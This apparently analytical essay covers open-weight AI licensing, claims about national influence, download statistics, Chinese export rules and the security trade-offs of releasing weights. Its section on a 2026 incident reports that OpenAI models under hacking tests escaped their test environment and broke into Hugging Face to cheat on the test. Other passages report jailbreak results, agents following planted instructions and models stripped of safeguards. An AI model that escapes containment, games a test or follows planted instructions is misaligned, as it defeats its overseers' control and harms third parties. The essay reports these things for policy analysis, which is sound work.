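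Competition with Chinese labs probably contributed, since a developer choosing between two similar models has reason to prefer the one with fewer conditions. But Mistral had used Apache 2.0 well before R1, and Meta kept its own terms for Llama 4 three months after R1. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analyst's commentary, gives a commercial explanation for Glimmer. Meta was never likely to earn much by selling access to a model of that size, so it gave up almost no revenue. Hardware makers and software vendors are reluctant to build products on a model with conditions, and Apache 2.0 removed Llama's user threshold, its use policy and its conditions on redistribution.

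Nvidia released much of its Nemotron family under its own licence. The licence allows commercial use and modification, but in 2025 it included a clause that ended a user's rights if the user disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. It had no user or revenue threshold, as one would expect from a company that sells chips.

Meta's most valuable open model, Muse Spark Open, has a restrictive licence despite the trend towards permissive terms. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found that the licence contains nearly every restriction he had criticised in recent years. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of permitted and forbidden uses, and companies that make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence to deploy the model. The terms also apply to the model's outputs,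 so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on them. That restriction is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's request in August that the government protect distillation.

Meta and Moonshot both restrict large companies, but their licences cover different ones. A host with $100 million in yearly revenue needs Moonshot's agreement to sell K3 but falls below Meta's threshold, which works out at $240 million a year. A retailer with $1 billion in revenue that builds a shopping assistant would apparently need Meta's permission, but Moonshot's clause on hosts would not affect it. Both companies allow free internal use.

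By late 2026, Meta and Alibaba had nearly the same licensing arrangement, with permissive terms for a small model and a revenue threshold for a flagship. Their governments have opposing aims, so the similarity probably has commercial causes. Lambert calls complicated licences an "unnecessary strategic risk" for labs trying to regain users, though he notes that licences have not yet determined which models people adopt.

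### A contract gives governments something to regulate

Moonshot's new terms may have made K3 easier for Washington to restrict. Under the MIT licence, an American host could download a Chinese model and sell access to it without dealing with its maker. The newsletter Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit that. A download might count as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of the relevant powers.

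Interconnected argues that revenue from a model gives governments a way to regulate it. A host that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is doing business with the company, and the Commerce Department could block that agreement using a little-used power over technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, Americans could no longer pay it, and a host that needs a contract to sell K3 would probably have to stop.

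This gives DeepSeek and Z.ai a reason to keep using the MIT licence even if they want a share of hosts' income. Moonshot does not seem to have worried enough about the risk to change its terms. Sanctions would matter less to companies that run K3 only for their own use, because they need no agreement.

### What happens when someone ignores the licence

Meta learned about ChatBIT only because the researchers had published a paper, and an army that kept its work secret would be harder to hold to the licence. To stop the researchers, Meta would have needed a court with authority over a Chinese military institute, and even a favourable ruling would not have removed the model from their computers.

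The legal basis for a claim is also uncertain. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are produced by an automated training process. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on contract law, and someone who gets the files from a third party might never have agreed to a contract. Lambert describes Meta's new licence as unproven in court and expects many companies to ignore it. He writes that almost nobody complied with the earlier requirements to display the names of Llama and Kimi, and he thinks Meta will pursue only the worst violations.

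Revenue clauses are easier to enforce than bans on harmful use because hosts advertise the models they offer. A company such as Microsoft also has lawyers, assets in many countries and a business relationship to protect. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack keeps it secret and is already willing to do worse than breach a licence.

In the model card for Muse Spark Open, Meta recommends that developers add guardrails suited to their own products, but neither the licence nor this recommendation can make a hostile user add them.

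## Does a country gain influence when others build on its open models?

The White House and OpenAI both assume that a country gains influence when foreigners build on its open models. Licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT do little to secure that influence, because they place almost no obligations on people who download a model. The influence would have to come from what users do afterwards.

The usual argument that a country gains influence starts with a foreign ministry or start-up downloading a model because it is good and free. The organisation's engineers adapt the model to the local language, train colleagues to work with it and write software around it. When they need more capacity, they buy the chips or cloud service that suit the model best. If enough organisations do the same, the developer's methods become the technical standard, and the model's answers spread its makers' values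 to people who did not choose it. The Just Security commentary *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that the country whose models the world builds on will earn the profits and have "enduring influence over security, standards, interoperability, and trust". A US congressional advisory body thinks that China's open models already give it a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026).

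Free software has sometimes given its owners this kind of influence. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, give the example of PyTorch, a programming library that came out of Meta. They argue that controlling such a platform lets its owners shape a whole field's default designs, working methods and benchmarks.

But replacing a model is often much easier than replacing PyTorch, which requires rewriting code. Many hosts accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced for its closed models, so a developer can switch by changing an address and a model name, then testing whether the new model works well enough. Chinese labs also use this format, which OpenAI established as a technical standard without publishing any weights.

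The link between using a country's open models and buying its chips or cloud services is also weak. If a Brazilian company runs Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, the hardware money goes to two American companies and Alibaba may get nothing. Cursor, an American company that sells coding tools, built on a Chinese model because it was the best open one available. China would gain more from such users if they also rented Alibaba's computers, or if Chinese models ran noticeably better on Chinese chips, but a permissive licence doesn't require either.

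### Counting downloads

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) measured adoption, the first part of this chain. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026 and assigned each to the United States, China or Europe by its developer's headquarters. Lambert has campaigned for more American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps his case, but the model list and the Hugging Face download figures are public.

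| Developer's region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, at about the time the White House published the AI Action Plan. Their lead grew from 23 million downloads at the end of that month to 428 million by March 2026.

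Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, though this covers only the ten most used open models each month.

China's lead in downloads depends on one company's Qwen models, which were downloaded 942 million times, about 82% of the Chinese total. Without them, Chinese labs would have had roughly 208 million downloads, far fewer than American labs.

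Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of downloads, partly because programmers use them in automated tests. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from six other labs combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

Lambert and Brand therefore devised a measure that compares a model $m$ only with others of similar size:

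$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D$ is the number of downloads $t$ days after release, and $C_{10}$ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age in the model's size class $b$. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at that age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. By May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, and the runner-up in its class, a Mistral model, had 6.1 million. Developers evidently don't avoid American open models when there is a good one of the right size, so America's problem was probably that its labs published too few.

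### What a download leaves out

In this count, a download is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files. A company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy therefore adds one download, while a test program that fetches a small model every night adds one each time. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that the other measures of use show the same trend.

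The method also changed around the time China took the lead. The figures up to 10 July 2025 exclude abnormal spikes, while those from August onwards include them. If automated traffic favours small Qwen models, the later gap looks bigger than it really is.

Other counts give different shares. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) quotes a *Financial Times* report of a study by MIT and Hugging Face, in which new Chinese models had 17% of downloads over a year and American ones 15.8%. Just Security puts the Chinese share at 41%. In Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only prominent language models, it is 56% of the cumulative total. A count of everything on Hugging Face also includes thousands of hobbyists' models and small tools for other purposes. All three counts put China ahead of the United States, so the order is more reliable than the size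 of the gap.

The bigger problem for the influence argument is that Lambert and Brand classified models by where the developer is, and their figures don't show where the users are. Download counts also don't show whether a model ended up in a product, which company's chips it ran on, or whether the user later bought anything from Alibaba. Lambert and Brand have good evidence that people adopt Chinese models, but it doesn't show whether adoption leads to sales or power.

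### How long a lead lasts

Lambert and Brand's history of the market suggests that adopting a model doesn't commit users to it for long. Europe led first, entirely because of two Mistral models, with 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, but its share was down to 4% two years later. American models led next, mostly because of Meta's Llama 3. Llama accounted for 37.4% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025 but had dropped out of the top ten by August. The Chinese company Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of open-model use on OpenRouter by January 2026.

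It is not clear that France gained much lasting influence from the months when Mistral's models were widely favoured. If influence depends on people continuing to use a country's models, its labs have to keep paying to develop and release better ones.

OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most users, and people who have adapted a model seem to switch more slowly. Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives despite few new releases. Cumulative downloads, by contrast, hide switching because the total never falls, even if everyone stops using the model.

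Price also matters a lot to these users. In WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Eugene Cheah, whose company gives start-ups access to many open models, compared choosing a model to choosing between a Ferrari and a Honda. Many of his customers are content with a model one step behind the best. Users who pick a Chinese model because it is cheap have little reason to keep using it when a cheaper one appears.

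### The 80 percent claim

Much of the writing about Chinese open models repeats the claim that 80% of American AI start-ups use them. The figure comes from a remark in *The Economist* in August 2025 by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said of entrepreneurs pitching to his firm, "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model."

Casado later explained that he meant 80% of the companies that used open models at all, which were only 20–30% of the applicants, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. The share of all applicants was therefore

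$$0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$$

In November 2025, VC Cafe still repeated the uncorrected claim, which put the figure at up to 80% of all start-ups pitching to the firm. A month later, APP's *China’s open-source AI models represent structural shifts to global AI economy*, a news agency report from Beijing, correctly limited the figure to open-source start-ups but treated it as proof of a structural shift in the world economy.

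Even the corrected figure is one investor's estimate of the companies that approached his firm, not a survey. Start-ups also often use several models, so a company in the 16–24% might do most of its work with a closed American one. The share is still striking for models that had hardly any American users a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in August that at least two established companies had also recently switched publicly to open models.

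### Do Chinese models spread Beijing's views?

The AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine Chinese models for political bias. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1), comparing them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

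By CAISI's assessment, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow hostile instructions that CAISI had planted in the material they were working on. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

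CAISI's political result gives some support to the idea that models carry values abroad. Smith and colleagues also note that users found DeepSeek unwilling to discuss Tiananmen Square. Some of this behavior is in the weights, so it reaches people who run the model themselves. But "four times as many" is a ratio, so the problem could be rare or common. Someone who uses the model to write code or sort invoices may never come across it. CAISI also measured only the models' answers and did not test whether they changed anyone's opinion.

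Users can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. Most users won't do this, though, and subtler biases would be harder to find and remove.

The security results have little to do with influence. A hijacked agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, who is more likely to be a criminal than a Chinese official. If anything, such weaknesses should discourage adoption. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, which is a reason to treat its results with caution, but researchers anywhere can repeat its tests because the weights are public.

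### What Beijing wants from open models

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this as a promise that Chinese labs will always publish. The second of Xi's four points about AI was that countries must keep it secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

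Webster suggests that Beijing might tolerate open releases because they could benefit China in several ways. Open models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, and the people who use it might come to view China more favourably or send business to its cloud companies. Cheap models also undercut the American labs' high prices, which might appeal to officials who resent the chip controls.

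Chinese labs have their own reasons to release open models. DeepSeek's fame showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff. These start-ups are also short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, so they have less business to lose by letting others run their models. China's open models may therefore result as much from chip shortages as from national strategy. A lab that obtained plenty of chips might keep its best model closed, whatever officials thought about influence.

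Beijing could stop the releases. Some observers expect it to do so once open models help dissidents, but Webster considers that unlikely because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks officials are more likely to act if open models become dangerous hacking tools. In a joint assessment in July 2026, the American and British governments judged recent Chinese models to be well behind in hacking ability.

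### The export rules of October 2026

In the month before Xi spoke, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. The limits might apply only to future models. In May, legal experts had proposed a tiered system at a roundtable summarized in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

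Industry representatives reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The proposal that followed was milder than the July story had suggested.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries announced that they planned to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The rules would not cover technology that is already public, including through open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they export anything in the draft. The public had until 15 November to comment.

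China would restrict the export of models that used more than $10^{26}$ training operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). China would also restrict any model trained on what it calls "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data".

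Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fall under the rules if its weights weren't already public. A successor of the same size would be covered. Most of the small Qwen models behind China's large download totals would be far below the limits on size and computing. Beijing could therefore hold back its flagship models and still lead in downloads for some time.

For now, the Chinese government seems to want flagship models published too. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies releasing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences, which officials would grant almost as soon as a company applied. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained permission for open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian.

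The Biden administration's rule on model weights had the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but exempted published models, whereas under the Chinese draft a lab would need a licence to publish a restricted model. The automatic licence adds little burden for the lab today, but it gives officials a list of what is about to leave the country and a procedure they could tighten later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, also concludes that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so.

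The tighter controls Beijing is seeking on AI exports exempt access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Washington had done nearly the opposite in June, when it restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's models although the weights never left the company. China's choice makes sense if it wants influence, because a foreign customer of DeepSeek's own service depends on DeepSeek every day, while someone who holds the weights depends on it only for the next version.

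### The view from countries that adopt

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Chinese open models had become popular in many developing countries as a good compromise between price and performance. APP likewise describes users in Southeast Asian governments and Latin American companies as choosing based on cost rather than taking a side. Governments also have a political reason to want open weights, which is their own independence. A country with the weights on its own computers can run the model without a foreign provider's permission, which gives it a form of sovereign AI.

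Rio de Janeiro's city government built an open model on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and published it in June 2026, days after the American order that cut off Fable. In a count like Lambert and Brand's, the model is a Qwen derivative and adds to China's share. For the city, it is a Brazilian model that neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off. Rio gained independence from American providers by building on Qwen, but doing so doesn't give Alibaba any say in how the city uses the model.

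Some countries fund open technology for the same reason. Smith and colleagues report that France's 2021 AI strategy funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads, partly to promote French competitiveness and digital sovereignty.

Open weights are of limited use to people without computing power. According to Webster, the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a government that rents it from an American cloud company has replaced one foreign supplier with another. Export controls on chips could then matter more to that country than where its model was made. A country that adopts an open model also depends on foreign labs for better versions, which is why China's October proposal worried people who already had a working copy of Qwen.

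A country can reduce that dependence by being ready to change models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes a family of models for Southeast Asian languages called SEA-LION. It has built versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen. Each time, it could reuse the regional training data and language tests it had developed.

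## What does openness cost in security, and does withholding restore it?

Criminals and hostile intelligence services can download the same files that let Rio de Janeiro run a model without a foreign company's permission. A developer that publishes weights can no longer see what users do with them, block those who misuse them or take the model back. The harm depends on what attackers could already do without the model and how soon somebody else would have published a similar one.

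### Marginal risk

NTIA's 2024 study judged open models by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If $H_1$ is the harm to expect over some period if the developer publishes the weights, and $H_0$ the harm to expect if it keeps them, then

$$\text{marginal risk} = H_1 - H_0$$

$H_0$ is never zero, because attackers have search engines, ordinary hacking software, older open models and accounts with closed providers. A dangerous model can therefore pose little marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already on Hugging Face.

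*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes a weakness of measuring marginal risk as a moving target, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose five labs in turn each publish a model that is 10% more useful to attackers than the best open model before it. Each lab can accurately report a small marginal risk, but the fifth model is 61% more useful to attackers than the best open model available before the first release.

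It also matters whether the baseline is an open or a closed model, because an open model is more useful to an attacker than an equally capable closed one. Once someone downloads a model, no provider monitors its use, and the user can remove its refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

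### How far behind are open models at hacking?

Hacking is the best-measured field. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

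AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of the tasks, while eight needed an expert with more than ten years of practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

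The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that had never been at the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model with the hacking skill to continue may also stall because it loses track of a long task.

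The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and so may have underestimated them. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the results don't cover biology or other fields. The estimate also compares the open models with closed ones that were no longer the best. In April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

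A lag of a few months is large when frontier models are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. April's models beat the trend, so the real difference by summer was probably greater.

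Later tests show no sign that open models caught up. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

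Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was as good at hacking as the closed frontier had been six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on general ability in the first part of 2026, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other work. But Barry and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

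The lag between closed and open models also depends on the milestone. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, in July, but in only one of ten attempts, when the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven. The three-month lag is the relevant one for a defender who worries about an attacker getting lucky once. Open models take longer to match the reliability of closed ones, and that lag is more relevant to a defender worried about reliable attacks on many targets at once.

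### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing. Eric Wallace and four colleagues at the company published the main results that August in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that somebody would remove the model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful work, so they did this themselves under controlled conditions and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

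They then compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 and with open models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1. It performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with the open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the open-model frontier by much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

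This was a better test than counting how often an unmodified model refuses harmful questions, because attackers can modify the model. Özcan and colleagues say the approach seems sensible but object that OpenAI judged the result by its own internal rules, without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

The conclusion still holds for gpt-oss, and more strongly than in 2025, because much better open models are now available. But it would not carry over to a new open model in late 2026. In 2025, OpenAI could say that its open model was weaker than a closed model that was itself below the danger level. That comparison is no longer as reassuring, because a model weaker than the best closed ones could still be very dangerous. In December 2026, AISI reported that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor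 GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, but it still thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models.

How a new model compares with other open models depends on how good it is, and GLM-5.3 has already set a high baseline. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment which found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 of computing. Firefox's maker had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed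 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though closed models did better.

A lab that published a model equal to GLM-5.3 in December 2026 would therefore add little to what attackers already have. OpenAI would add a great deal if it published GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's 2025 method would probably detect this difference, which is a good reason for other labs to copy the method.

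### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with reduced safeguards. Uren reports that the models escaped the test environment through OpenAI's infrastructure, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the incident on 21 July and brought in outside experts to study the models' behaviour. After further investigation, it attributed most of the intrusion to IM1, an unreleased research model.

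The attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that made the company's computers run the attacker's code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions over a weekend, in which the attacker collected passwords and moved between internal systems. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model had attacked it.

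Closed models' safeguards blocked the records of the intrusion, which were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face's engineers ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, find which passwords the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. No stolen passwords or attack code left the company during the analysis.

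This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders when they most need help, but it is a single case. Nobody has measured how often providers refuse legitimate investigators, or how much slower Hugging Face would have been without any AI model.

A provider could also address the problem without publishing weights, by setting up an emergency service for investigators whose identity it has checked or by letting a company keep a private copy of a closed model for such occasions. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

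The models that carried out the intrusion were closed, and one was unreleased, so withholding the weights did not protect Hugging Face from them. But OpenAI could switch its models off and investigate its own records. If a criminal had run the same attack with a downloaded model, the developer would have had no such records.

### Who gets the capability anyway?

Withholding a model can at most delay the people who would misuse it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, mathematically models the possibility that it delays defenders longer than attackers. A well-funded attacker who can't get a closed model might steal it, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign lab to release an equally capable one. A small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer probably can't do most of this, and might wait longer.

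Commey divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who act only if access is cheap and easy, and defenders. When access is restricted, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate $\lambda_S$ and defenders at a rate $\lambda_D$. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years.

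Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when

$$\lambda_S > \lambda_D$$

that is, when adversaries find substitutes faster. Publication removes the wait for everyone. By some later date $t$, it has added

$$\Delta C_i = q_i\, e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

to the expected capability of group $i$, where $q_i$ is how useful the model is to that group and the exponential term is the chance that the group would still have been waiting. In Commey's main example, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year publication has raised the chance that a defender has the capability by about 50 percentage points, and the chance that an adversary has it by about 39.

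Defenders gain more in this example, but that alone doesn't justify publication. Opportunistic attackers would rarely have found a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of the model. Attackers may also get more out of the same model than defenders do, and the developer can't undo the release. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries, publication helps adversaries more from the start.

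Commey compares groups of people rather than countries, but also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. If an American lab withholds a model from such a state, it takes nothing away. Releasing the model with its default safeguards is then better than keeping control of it when

$$\Delta b + \Delta h_D - \Delta m > \rho\,\Delta I$$

Here $\Delta h_D$ is the harm defenders prevent with the model each period, $\Delta m$ is the extra opportunistic misuse, and $\Delta b$ is the other benefits, such as privacy and competition. $\Delta I$ is the one-time harm from permanently losing control, and $\rho$ is the discount rate on future effects. One country's restraint can therefore still be worthwhile if it prevents enough crime by people who would otherwise have no comparable model. Restraint is most effective against a rival state when that state is far behind and nobody else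 is about to publish an equivalent model.

Commey then compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with hardly any. Under the main assumptions, early access for defenders did slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control did clearly worse, and publication with hardly any safeguards did worst.

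The paper tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, defender-first access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. The share in which permanent control was best rose from 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% of those with the most. Safeguards were often worthwhile even though skilled users can remove them, because they deter casual attackers.

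These percentages are not the odds that publishing is right, because Commey chose the ranges for illustration. When he widened them, control was best almost as often as publication with safeguards (32.3% against 33.4%). Most of the combinations also assume that open release has greater everyday benefits than control. The useful part of the paper is its list of what someone would have to measure before claiming that withholding a model makes people safer.

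### A six-month head start

AISI's lag can go into one of Commey's formulas, provided nobody takes the result as a forecast. Suppose that a lab gives a new model to selected defenders and publishes the weights six months later. The head start is useful to a defender who has put protection in place before the lab publishes and before attackers find a substitute. The probability of that is

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

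where $\tau$ is the length of the head start and $\mu$ the rate at which defenders finish their work.

If attackers wait an average of four months for a substitute, the short end of AISI's estimate, then $\lambda_S = 1/4$ per month. If defenders need an average of three months, $\mu = 1/3$ per month. The fraction is then 0.571, the term in brackets is 0.970, and $P$ is about 55%. The table repeats the calculation with other invented speeds for defenders and with the long end of AISI's range.

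| Defenders' average time to put protection in place | Attackers wait 4 months on average | Attackers wait 7 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 87% |
| 3 months | 55% | 66% |
| 9 months | 27% | 34% |

The defenders' speed matters much more than the lag. If defenders took nine months to act, a lab would achieve little by keeping its model secret for longer, because attackers would probably have something similar by then.

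The formula assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute in any month. This fits theft better than it fits a competitor's release, which happens on a particular day. If the substitute arrived exactly four months after the start, defenders who needed three months on average would succeed about 74% of the time. Commey also warns that the lag between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs. An attacker who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open release, while one who downloads Kimi K3 still has to find enough chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64.

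Anthropic tried such a head start in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Glasswing began, and the paper says that models with similar capabilities to Mythos Preview have now arrived. Barry's estimate is less alarming, because a lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

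The 10,000 vulnerabilities are evidence that defenders used the time. But a flaw that a defender has found stays dangerous until somebody writes a repair and users install it. The Firefox experiment concerns this interval, and suggests that AI has made installing repairs more urgent, because an attacker no longer needs to find the flaw if the repair reveals it.

Z.ai also held GLM-5.3 back at first. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (*ChinaTechNews*, 2026) reports that only trusted partners had the model when the company announced it, and that Z.ai launched a service for finding flaws in code at the same time. Z.ai released the weights within weeks. That left very little time to repair much software, but the release shows that a company committed to open weights can still release them in stages.

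### Why some labs withhold and others release

Anthropic's safety case for closed weights starts with the control a company keeps by running its own model. The company can respond to misuse after launch, and it can release a new capability to a few people first and watch what happens. Anthropic's policy is to require stronger safeguards and better protection of the weights as models become more capable. Releasing the weights is irreversible, so the company could not correct its mistake if it had misjudged the danger.

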